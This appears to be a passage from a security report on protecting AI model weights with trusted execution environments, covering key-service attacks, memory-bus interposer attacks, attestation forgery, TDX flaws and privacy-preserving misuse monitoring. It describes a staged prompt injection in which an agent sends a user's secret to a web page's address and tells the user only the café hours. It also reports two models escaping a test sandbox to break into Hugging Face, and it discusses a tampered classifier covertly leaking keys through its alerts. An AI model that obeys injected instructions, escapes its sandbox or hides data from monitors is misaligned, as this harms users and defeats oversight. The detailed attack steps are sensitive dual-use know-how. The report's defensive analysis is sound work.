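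Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this reason. An attacker can also enter earlier, through an engineer's workstation or through the compilers and other tools the developer downloads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that build tools for Intel's SGX came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced the tools. Malware can also persist in a saved template of the build machine, so that every machine the developer later creates from it starts out infected.

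Even after an honest build, the other parties need to know that the image matches its source. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, analysts can compare the two with specialised tools. For WhatsApp's service, NCC Group reports that Cloudflare, which is independent of Meta, also keeps a public log of the signed TEE images. The log gives investigators a record that Meta cannot quietly rewrite, although it doesn't stop a bad image from running.

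### The key service and the stolen administrator account

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's most instructive example, a thief attacks the developer's administrator account rather than the TEE. The developer keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's cloud storage and the key in Amazon's key management service (KMS). The release policy allows decryption only for a TEE with the approved measurements. The thief takes over the account, perhaps by tricking an employee into entering a password on a fake login page.

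The thief finds the encrypted weight file in storage and checks the account's settings to see which key protects it. He edits that key's policy to give himself permission to decrypt, uses the KMS to decrypt the key that encrypts the file, and then decrypts the weights on his own machine. The TEE's memory stays protected throughout, and he doesn't have to forge an attestation because the new policy no longer requires one.

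With a KMS, a thief who has permission to use a key doesn't need to know it. Everyone who can grant that permission therefore becomes a target, including people who cannot decrypt anything under the current policy but can edit it.

Who those people are depends on which of the three locations is used for the KMS. If it is the cloud provider's own KMS, they are the developer's cloud administrators and the provider itself, which has physical and network access to the service. This is a poor fit for a system meant to avoid trusting the provider.

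An attacker with a stolen cloud account can't reach a KMS on the developer's own machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, since those machines have administrators too. This setup also requires a connection across an outside network, and an error in the developer's own attestation checks could let an attacker substitute a malicious image and receive the key.

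If the KMS runs inside the TEE, nobody outside can edit the key's release policy. Where the TEE has no persistent storage, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest never shutting it down, so that the key stays in its encrypted memory. If the power fails, however, the key is lost, and the developer can recover only from another TEE that holds the key or from another copy of the weights, which then needs its own protection. Updates are also awkward, because the old program has to pass the key to its successor. The code that decides which successors to accept then replaces the release policy, and attackers will look for errors in it.

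Two simpler measures help in all three cases. The developer can log every decryption and investigate unexpected ones. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. A server loads them when it starts, so the connection could stay closed most of the time. A thief with a stolen account would have to cause a restart or wait for the connection to open.

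None of this helps against a thief who already has the encrypted file and is waiting for a way to decrypt it, such as a leaked key or a powerful enough quantum computer. The developer can't stop him by changing the key, because the stolen copy still opens with the old one. That is a reason to restrict access even to encrypted weights. The encryption itself may also be faulty. Trail of Bits disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential-computing systems that use LUKS2, a Linux disk-encryption format. These vulnerabilities let attackers with access to the storage extract and modify confidential data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that a cipher can safely encrypt only so much data under one key. This limit matters more for weights than for most files, since a developer that uses the same key for several very large models may exceed it.

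### Attacks outside the design

Confidential inference protects the copy of the weights that is answering requests. The developer usually has others, which may include a readable copy left over from training, backups, and copies on machines where researchers study the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic restrict their design to inference and warn that insecure backups can defeat it. A thief will prefer the least protected copy, so a developer that moves its public service into TEEs but leaves its research servers unchanged mainly redirects thieves to those servers. RAND's security levels address this by requiring developers to keep copies few and centralized and to restrict access to them. Confidential computing doesn't replace either measure.

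Anyone who can query a model can try to copy it through its answers. In distillation, the copier sends a very large number of prompts, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights and may be less capable, but it can reproduce much of the behaviour that the developer paid to create. Anthropic has publicly warned that Chinese actors collected Claude's answers in bulk. Isolation and attestation can work normally without stopping such a campaign, because every request in it can be one that the service is meant to answer. Developers have to rely instead on account checks, usage limits and monitoring for patterns that look like systematic collection.

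A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, such as those on helping with weapons. A trusted execution environment (TEE) does not prevent jailbreaks, because its attestation identifies the program that is running, not the purpose of a request.

In prompt injection, a third party puts a harmful instruction in material that the model reads for the user. Shiina and colleagues staged a case with an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, running in confidential-computing hardware. The user told the agent a secret, asked it not to disclose the secret outside, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page that the agent fetched contained an instruction to send the secret to a "verification" address without mentioning it. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours. The experiment used invented data and a single scenario,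 so it does not show how often such attacks succeed, but one success is enough to show that a TEE does not prevent this kind of leak.

Prompt injection normally endangers the user's data, not the weights. The weights could also be at risk if an agent can run commands on the virtual machine that holds them, because an injected command would then run inside the protected boundary. Developers can avoid this by running the agent's tools on a separate machine.

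The authorised model can itself cause harm. In July 2026, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers host AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports the case and similar incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A TEE would not have stopped those models, because it keeps outsiders from looking in but does not stop the program inside from acting on the outside world. Containing a model requires a sandbox, which restricts what the model can reach, and someone to watch what it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxes during research with close monitoring in internal use and safeguards against misuse once customers have access.

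### Hidden prompts and misuse monitoring

Defences against distillation and jailbreaks work better when the provider can read users' prompts. The provider can't do this if prompts are encrypted so that only the TEE can read them. A service that protects only the weights avoids this problem, because its front end can still read and check every prompt. The need to monitor prompts is therefore a much stronger objection to promising users complete privacy than to requiring confidential computing for weights.

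A classifier, a smaller model that looks for signs of misuse, can run inside the TEE and block a dangerous request before the main model answers it. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that the most serious risks often become visible only over several interactions, since someone may probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate several accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together look like an attempted cyber attack.

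Anthropic initially responded by requiring business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. OpenAI instead proposed Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted under keys the customer controls. Automated systems compare related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes a similar scheme that Anthropic announced in September. The data stay in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, and alerts go straight to the customer.

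OpenAI's August announcement specifies who sees what but does not state that the automated review runs in a TEE. The company is testing confidential computing in a companion product, Private Inference, which it opened to a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Combining the two would put both the model and the misuse monitoring inside attested hardware, the arrangement that supporters of private AI services favour. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, makes the general case for it in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, arguing that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to conversations.

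The arrangement would let users verify which monitoring program runs and what it may send out, instead of relying on a written promise. The provider would also benefit, especially when a customer hosts the model, because a customer who removed the classifier would change the measurements and lose access to the weights.

Confidential computing's weaknesses appear when the classifier has to do more than block single requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, notes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time. The TEE therefore has to save an encrypted history on outside storage and keep the key from everyone else, which raises the problems of key release again. If each customer's history has a separate key, the classifier also has trouble recognising one attacker who uses accounts at several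 customers.

The alerts also reveal some information. An alert that names one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels has 64 possible values, so it can carry six bits. A tampered classifier could therefore encode a 128-bit encryption key from a user's prompt in 22 alerts. Alerts from an intact classifier reveal far less, but Shiina and colleagues are right that restricting an output's format does not make it harmless. Users also need assurance about the code that produces it.

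False alarms are harder to settle when the provider cannot read the conversation, because it has to act on the alert alone or ask the customer for the text. OpenAI lets customers share material when they appeal, which helps those flagged by mistake, but a customer who is the attacker will share nothing. The Indian Express found few details on how OpenAI will handle false positives, and Gogia observes that the customer now has to do the investigating. The promise of no human access has one exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

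Tetali himself names appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each change to the measured program alters the measurements that users check, and a provider may want to change its classifier often as attackers adapt. The provider could leave the program unchanged by loading the classifier's weights separately, as it does the model's, but users would then know less about the classifier that screens their prompts. Publishing the weights would restore that knowledge, but attackers could use them to practise evading the classifier.

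Shiina and colleagues propose a system, CORDE, that lets some information out of the TEE and holds the provider to account for it. Anything derived from a user's prompt stays in the TEE by default. Before the program sends any of it to the provider or a third party, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that runs in a second TEE, and wait for confirmation. The user can read the entries later. The user's software also checks that the AI service writes to the same log that the user reads, so the provider can't show the user a separate, clean log. On AppWorld, a test in which agents make frequent calls to outside services, CORDE added 0.44% to the time per task on an NVIDIA H100.

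In the café case, the user would find the secret in the log and could ask for an investigation. A second agent inside the TEE would then read the conversation and report the cause to the provider without revealing the secret. This partly solves the problem of incidents while slowing the system only slightly. But the log records leaks without preventing them, and somebody has to read the entries. The design also depends on the provider caring about its reputation, since a dishonest provider could hide information in entries that look innocent. Nor does it help against a malicious customer, who can read the log but does not want to report himself.

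### Which attackers it stops

The table assumes a service that uses confidential computing to protect its weights, on hardware that works as the manufacturer intends.

| Attacker | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thief who copies the encrypted weight file | For now | He lacks the key, but can keep the file in case the key leaks or the cipher fails |
| Intruder in the hypervisor, or dishonest cloud administrator | Yes, if he cannot change the release policy | The host sees only ciphertext, and altered software fails attestation |
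| Customer who hosts the model | By software, yes; by physical attack, no | NVIDIA excludes physical attack from its threat model |
| Thief with the developer's cloud administrator account | Not if the key is in the cloud provider's KMS | He edits the policy and decrypts the weights outside the TEE |
| Host operator who starts a retired, vulnerable image | Only if the key service rejects its measurements | The old image is genuine, so its attestation is valid |
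| Attacker who exploits a bug in the serving program | No | His code runs inside the protected memory |
| Attacker who controls the build server | No | The developer approves the altered image and its measurements |
| Insider with access to a training copy or backup | No | That copy lies outside the TEE |
| User who distils the model from its answers | No | He needs only the outputs that the service provides |
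| User who jailbreaks the model | No | Attestation does not judge requests |
| Author of a web page with injected instructions | No | The agent itself sends the data out |
| Authorised model that takes harmful actions | No | A TEE does not limit what the program inside it does |
| Operator who shuts the machine down | No | Availability is outside the design, though he does not obtain the weights |

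## The case against trusting today's hardware under physical attack

Anyone who can open a server can try to watch the traffic between its processor and its memory. In September and October 2025, university researchers disclosed three attacks of this kind: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Together, they broke the TEEs in several generations of Intel and AMD server processors. Each used an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its slot. The cheapest of the three cost less than 50 euros, and the other two cost less than $1,000 each.

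The researchers argue that an attestation gives no reason to trust a machine unless the verifier also knows who has physical access to it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the hardware, yet many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. A developer who puts a valuable model on someone else's server often has the same aim.

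### Deterministic memory encryption

When a TEE on an Intel or AMD server processor writes to memory, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This deterministic encryption hides the value, but an observer can still see when it recurs at that address.

Suppose a program works through a secret number two binary digits at a time, and writes each pair to the same place in memory. Only four pairs are possible. The observer first watches the program process a number he already knows, and notes the ciphertext that each pair produces:

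| Value written | Ciphertext on the memory bus |
|---|---|
| 00 | 7F |
| 01 | 21 |
| 10 | C4 |
| 11 | 9A |

The program then starts on the secret number, and the observer sees C4, 7F, 9A, 21. He looks these up in his table and reads off 10, 00, 11, 01. He now has eight digits of the secret without knowing the encryption key.

The method works only if the observer can list the likely values in advance. Real processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and a block of model weights has far too many possible values to list, so an observer could not feasibly copy a model's weights this way. Cryptographic keys are much more exposed because signing programs use them in small pieces, as in the example. The signing code that Chuang and colleagues attacked first fills a table with values that anyone can compute. It then looks up a series of entries, using the next few digits of the secret key to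 choose each one. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts as the table filled, matched them with the later lookups, and recovered the key from a single signing operation.

Cryptographers protect such programs from observers by writing "constant-time" code, whose running time and memory access pattern don't depend on the secret. That precaution fails here because the observer recognises the values themselves.

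Chip designers can avoid the repetition by having the processor mix a counter into the encryption and change it at every write, so that the same value looks different each time. But the processor then has to store and protect a counter for every block of memory, and this overhead grows with the amount of memory. Intel's earlier SGX technology for PCs had stronger protection but covered at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte, and also gave up the checks that detect altered or outdated data. Large models need that much memory, so AI developers can't simply return to the older design.

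### How the three attacks differ

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already attacked the memory bus. The processor sends memory addresses unencrypted, and they inferred a program's secrets from the order in which it used those addresses. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of that earlier equipment at about $170,000. At that price, companies that relied on TEEs could argue that only a well-funded laboratory would attempt such an attack, but the newer attacks undercut this argument.

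WireTap is a passive attack in which the interposer only records traffic. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to build a dictionary of ciphertexts on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types in common use, and extracted an SGX attestation key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that relies on TEEs, puts the attack's duration at under 45 minutes. The researchers then forged attestations that Intel's own verification software accepted.

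Battering RAM is an active attack whose interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects some memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt protected data, or save an old ciphertext and restore it later, which the processor decrypts as though it were current. On SGX, this let researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham read and write protected memory at will. The attack followed BadRAM, from 2024, in which members of the same team made a memory module report twice its real capacity. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software but left the underlying hardware exposed. Battering RAM evades the start-up check for this kind of manipulation because it starts redirecting addresses only after the check has finished.

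The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack complements Battering RAM, since WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity.

TEE.fail extends WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and therefore to Intel TDX. It also defeats AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops a malicious hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but doesn't hide the traffic from someone monitoring the memory bus.

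| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Passive, records traffic | Active, redirects addresses | Passive, records traffic |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the host software | Physical access and control of the operating system kernel |
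| Products broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the attacker gains | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing of SGX memory; corruption or replay of protected data | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

The Intel and AMD results in the TEE.fail column differ in which keys were taken. TEE.fail extracted the key on which all of an Intel machine's attestations depend, but on AMD machines it extracted keys belonging to a program running in the virtual machine. The AMD leak is serious, but it doesn't by itself let anyone forge an AMD attestation.

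The need to control the kernel excludes a cleaner or a burglar with no password, but it doesn't exclude the operators and intruders who already control the host, and confidential computing exists to protect against them. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, while the Ritual engineer estimates about 15 minutes, and either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

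The Hacker News reports another interposer attack, DDRop, which costs under $200 and works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. It exploits their lack of a freshness guarantee, which would ensure that memory returns the latest data rather than an older copy.

### What one extracted attestation key can do

An extracted attestation key is more dangerous than the exposed contents of a single server because a thief can use the key anywhere. A developer therefore can't limit the damage just by guarding the servers that run its models.

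Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine, which is used to certify that machine's attestation keys. With it, they created their own attestation keys and signed whatever they liked. The machine had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", so a verifier would have seen a fully patched processor. According to the Ritual engineer, one of their forged attestations passed verification at that level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

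Suppose a thief has copied a developer's encrypted weight file. He buys a server with a suitable Intel processor, extracts the processor's attestation key at home and contacts the developer's key service, which sends its random challenge. He writes an attestation containing the challenge, the measurements of the approved serving program and a public key of his own, then signs it with the extracted key. The signature traces back to Intel and the measurements match, so the service encrypts the weight key with his public key and sends it to him. He can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. Guards at the developer's data centre could not have stopped him, because he never went near it.

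The service may also request evidence from an NVIDIA GPU. Chuang and colleagues found that they could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They didn't have to break the GPU, because the check didn't establish that the GPU and CPU belonged to the same machine. They then ran two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, and both passed the NVIDIA check. Both applications relied on dstack, a toolkit from the cloud company Phala for running software in TDX.

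The researchers showed that unprotected machines could pass the checks, but they did not steal a commercial model's weights. The theft described above would use that result against a key service that accepts any genuine Intel machine with the right measurements. A service that also restricts which machines may receive the key would not release it to the thief.

Their attacks on blockchain networks come closer to real key theft. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, which runs private transactions inside SGX, and the network sent them the secret from which it derives its other keys. Chuang and colleagues later read one machine's private key directly from protected memory, without forging anything, and used it to decrypt the network's master key, which all its validating machines share.

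This second route matters for Pattern Labs and Anthropic's proposal to keep the weight key inside the TEE and pass it from one TEE to the next. If fifty servers hold the same weight key, a thief needs to compromise only one of them to get it.

Users' data are at risk in the same way. A dishonest host can answer a user's attestation request with a forgery that contains the host's own public key. The user's software then encrypts the prompt with that key, and the host can read it.

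### The vendors' reply

Wombatech (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from the threat models for their TEEs. Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work, but say they never promised that their products would stop them.

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel had published these limits in 2021, so it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack of that name affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat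 model excludes physical attacks. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a report from researchers including members of the Battering RAM team.

The exclusion assumes that the chip protects against software attacks while the data centre keeps strangers away from the chip. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how the platform behind it is physically protected, and notes that owners can show which platforms they control.

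This reply fairly answers the charge that the companies concealed a defect, and customers can reasonably use the products if they know and trust the place where the hardware stands. But a host who can attach an interposer can get at the model owner's secrets, so the companies concede that confidential computing doesn't remove the need to trust the host. It only narrows that trust from all the host's software and administrators to the people who can open the machines.

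### Large clouds, small hosts and customers' premises

How much this concession matters depends on who can open the machines.

The vendors' argument is strongest in a large cloud. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, and considers Amazon's and Microsoft's comparable. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, find the right server, install the interposer while the system is in use and get the data out, and several people would probably notice.

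The provider also has strong business reasons not to attack its own customers. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, argues that one whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar cloud business that stole from its customers. This argument is persuasive about a company's policy but less so about a technician whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened, since the technician doesn't own the business and may have a legitimate reason to open servers every day.

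Governments are a harder case. The Ritual engineer warns that a state could compel a provider to help and forbid it to tell the customer. As evidence of scale, the engineer cites more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023, but these are secret demands for records, not orders to attach an interposer. The engineer also supposes that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every chip and could be forced to surrender them, but admits this is speculation. Still, a developer that hosts a model abroad has to consider what the local government could require of the data centre.

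A developer that uses a small host has to find out for itself how good the physical security is. Companies such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out whole machines with TDX, which gives the developer more control over the software than a large cloud usually does. But at a small company, the same person may administer the host software and repair the servers, which would give that person both kinds of access that TEE.fail needs. The developer can reduce the risk by inspecting the site, keeping its servers in a locked cage and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server.

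The attestation does not reveal any of this. The Ritual engineer observes that a TDX attestation from an OVH server looks the same as one from a server in an attacker's garage.

The vendors' reply gives a model owner almost no reassurance when the server is on a customer's own premises. The customer may be the one the developer wants to hide the weights from. They can practise on an identical server first, then attack the real one without guards to stop them. The promise that a developer can sell a proprietary model without trusting the customer therefore holds only if the customer uses only software attacks.

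The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to protect many models. A hospital that runs a speech model has little reason to risk being sued for copying it, and a contract with penalties and inspections adds to the deterrent. This is not enough for a model whose theft would endanger the public, because a lawsuit does not recover the weights. It also may not deter a customer that is a front for a hostile state.

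The same hardware can protect the customer's own data well in this setting, since the customer has no motive to attack the hardware physically. The developer, who has no access to the building, would have to attack through software.

### RAND's condition on physical protection

The 2025 results show that the CPUs in today's confidential AI servers don't meet RAND's condition that a TEE at SL4 and SL5 resist physical attack. The GPUs also lack tamper protection, but adding it only to them would leave the key exposed in the CPU's memory, because the CPU handles the key first in NVIDIA's design. This supports the requirement in the SL5 draft for accelerators that control their own isolation and hold their own keys.

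Guarding the building may be good practice, but it does not fully make up for the chip's weakness. Attackers at SL4 can recruit people who work inside, and a recruited technician could use an interposer to exploit that weakness.

The low price also means that states, the attackers considered at SL4 and SL5, are not the only ones capable of physical attacks on a processor. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could carry out theirs. The insiders and criminals that SL3 is meant to stop could now manage the technical part of such an attack if they already had access to the hardware. A developer that adopts confidential computing at SL3 shouldn't count on it against an insider who can handle the servers.

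### Proving where a machine stands

If trust depends on the building that houses the machine, the key service needs evidence of the machine's location. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) observes that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. It uses "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that the attesting hardware belongs to a known provider's facility.

The simplest version is a list of approved processors. A developer with its own data centres can record each machine's identity at installation and configure the key service to refuse all others. A key extracted from a server bought elsewhere would then be useless, because it can attest only to that server, which isn't on the list. The thief would have to attack a listed machine inside a guarded data centre. This small change in policy would improve security a lot, and a developer with a fixed set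 of servers could adopt it without waiting for new technology. Phala, whose software TEE.fail had defeated, now promises its customers that their programs run only on approved CPUs in verified data centres.

Developers that rent from others need the provider to supply the evidence. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement works roughly like a signed inventory:

1. When the provider installs a server, the server generates a platform identity.
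2. The provider signs a token stating that this identity belongs to its fleet.
3. The processor includes the identity in every attestation.
4. The verifier checks that the identity in the attestation matches the one in the token.

The Ritual engineer considers this the most important near-term development because any hosting company could sign such tokens, not only the largest clouds. But the scheme is optional, and when the engineer wrote, Intel had not yet released the tools for it and AMD had announced no equivalent.

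Data Center Execution Assurance, a research design described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025), combines the processor's attestation with evidence from a TPM, a security chip that records what software the host started. The two sets of measurements overlap, so a verifier can check that they describe the same machine. Time limits on the replies help expose a host that forwards the verifier's challenge to a machine elsewhere. Unlike Intel's scheme, the design also checks the hypervisor, but it takes more work to integrate.

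The large clouds already offer different evidence of where a machine is running. According to the Ritual engineer, Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in its cloud. Google signs no statement tying an Intel or AMD processor to its premises, though it does certify the virtual TPM it gives each machine. Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, announced a check for Google's cloud in *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'*. AWS issues Nitro attestations itself, so they identify the provider. However, Nitro doesn't isolate memory by encryption as Intel and AMD do, and the Ritual engineer concludes that it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access.

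If a provider won't sign anything, other people can vouch for where its hardware is housed. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* describes an alliance of blockchain companies, including Phala, Secret Network and Flashbots, that aims to verify this. When the Ritual engineer reviewed the project, the only working part was the use of human witnesses to confirm that particular machines are under a provider's control. The engineer doubts that checking processors one by one can scale, and found no public register that outsiders could query.

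All of these methods leave a gap after the check. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest operator who removes an approved machine from its data centre. The machine keeps its identity and continues to pass until the token expires or the provider updates its inventory, so short-lived tokens would narrow the gap. Phala promises to detect relocated hardware immediately, but the alliance's planned continuous monitoring system was not yet operating at the time of the engineer's review.

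A location proof also does not protect against an attack inside the approved building, because the proof remains true while the technician attaches the interposer. On a customer's premises, it would only confirm that the person the developer is worried about has the machine.

### Revoking a stolen key

Once a developer or chip maker learns that an attestation key has leaked, verifiers can stop accepting it. This works well if the theft depended on a flaw that an update can remove. AMD builds a form of revocation into its processors by deriving the signing key from a secret root seed and the firmware version. After an update, the chip signs with a new key, which a thief cannot calculate from the old one. The scheme depends on the root seed staying secret, but Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) extracted the seed from an older generation of AMD processors using only software.

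A factory reset offers another way to recover on Intel platforms. The Ritual engineer explains that it gives the machine a new identity and invalidates the provider's earlier endorsements. Forgeries made under the old identity then fail if the key service requires a current endorsement.

Interposer attacks weaken both remedies because changing the key does not fix the flaw. An attacker who still has access to the server can repeat the attack and extract the new key, and one who bought the server for the purpose can buy another. Revoking keys one at a time therefore protects a service poorly if it accepts every genuine processor, and much better if it accepts only a short list of machines.

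Revocation also requires somebody to notice the theft. A forged attestation carries a valid signature, so the key service will accept it. The developer has to look for indirect signs, such as a request from a machine that should be switched off, or the same platform appearing in two places. By the time the developer finds one, the thief may already have decrypted the model. Revocation would then only block further releases of the decryption key, which the thief no longer needs.

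### Repairing the hardware

Chip makers can fix some vulnerabilities to physical attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August, describes an attack that could let someone run their own code on the AMD Security Processor, the part of the chip that signs attestations. AMD repeats that the attack is outside the threat model because it requires physical access. AMD still supplied fixes for four series of EPYC server processors as "defense-in-depth" measures, and released the first of them in November 2025.

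AMD sometimes does more than it promises in its threat model. A developer still has to make sure its hosts install the fix and its key service checks for it. AMD notes that the update for the EPYC 7003 series did not change the boot-loader version, so a key service that compares only that number couldn't distinguish a repaired machine from a vulnerable one. The bulletin lists a separate platform-information bit for the fixed server products, which verifiers should presumably check.

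AMD could make this repair because the fault was in firmware. But memory encryption is built into the processor's circuitry, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change it. The researchers expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Servers bought today will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 models with performance cores have a setting that stores a cryptographic check value with the data in memory. Intel recommends it against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. The setting doesn't stop a passive observer from building a dictionary, as in WireTap and TEE.fail, because these attacks leave the data unchanged.

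A full repair would need memory encryption whose output never repeats, covers a terabyte or more of memory and doesn't slow the server too much. Chuang and colleagues leave this to further research, and neither Intel nor AMD offered a new design in response to TEE.fail. The Trustless TEE Initiative is taking a more radical approach, seeking open hardware whose buyers need not trust the chip maker or the operator. One of its projects would regenerate a chip's secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the silicon, which probing the chip would tend to destroy. The Ritual engineer describes that project as a four-year programme, and the group's complete new TEE still needs a feasibility study.

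## Flaws that need no physical access

Chip makers exclude interposer attacks from their threat models, but they cannot exclude attacks that use only the host's software, because TEEs are meant to stop those. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers published at least three software-only attacks that defeat AMD's SEV-SNP and one that defeats Intel's TDX. All of these attacks require full control of the host, which a dishonest cloud administrator already has and an intruder can get by taking over the hypervisor.

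### Google's review of Intel TDX

The most detailed evidence comes from an Intel-invited review of the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that sits between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machines (CVMs) on a server. The hypervisor still controls when a CVM runs and how much memory it gets, but it must do so through the module. The module can access the private memory of the CVMs it manages, so a serious flaw in it can expose all of them.

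Version 1.5 of the module introduced live migration, which moves a running CVM to another server, and partitioning, which lets a CVM contain smaller virtual machines. Version 1.5 has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports what a team at Google found when it examined the new code during 2025. Intel supplied documentation and guidance. The team mostly read the code by hand, with some help from Google's Gemini models. It also had a TDX server for testing attacks, which Google had lacked when it reviewed version 1.0 in 2023.

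The team found five vulnerabilities. The worst, which lets a host take over a CVM completely, has a severity score of 7.9 out of 10. The other four score between 4.1 and 4.4 and let an attacker read memory that belongs to the module. One of these could let a host read up to eight kilobytes of the module's working data by sending a malformed migration message. This data includes random values that the module relies on to make other attacks harder. The remaining three exploit speculative execution, in which a processor executes instructions it predicts will be needed and leaves traces of data it should not have accessed. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the project, reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

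The count of five flaws in TDX is incomplete because the team did not look for side channels that reveal a CVM's memory accesses. It also had no source code for MCHECK, the closed program that checks whether the platform is set up correctly, and it left out Intel's migration helper program, which was not ready.

Some defences held up. The team considered whether a host could export the same page of memory twice during a migration and compare the ciphertexts to learn whether the page had changed. The module prevents this by advancing a counter that it mixes into the encryption. To defeat this, the host would have to run the counter until it returned to its starting value, which the team estimated would take about 2,285 years.

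### How a protected virtual machine became debuggable

A CVM's attributes include "migratable", which allows the provider to move the CVM to another server, and "debug", which allows the host to read its memory. The module is supposed to refuse any CVM that has both. A careful customer sends secrets to the CVM only after checking the attestation to confirm that debug is off.

When a provider moves a CVM, the receiving host creates an empty one, and the module fills it from an encrypted bundle that describes the original. The bundle takes a while to process, so the module pauses whenever the host has urgent work waiting. Swidowski and colleagues turned that pause into an attack:

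1. The host starts the import. The module decrypts the attributes, confirms that the CVM is migratable and not in debug mode, and writes them into the new CVM.
2. The host floods the processor with interrupts, so the module pauses and hands back control.
3. The host calls a different function, meant for setting up a brand-new CVM. It asks for debug mode and also supplies an invalid value for another setting. The function writes the debug attribute, then reaches the invalid value and stops with an error. It does not restore the old attribute.
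4. The host resumes the import. The module does not check the attributes again.
5. The CVM is now in debug mode, so the module lets the host read the key that decrypts the migration data. Those data include everything in the CVM's memory.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The module applied the right rule only when it wrote the attribute, and it had no record that an import was already under way when the second function ran.

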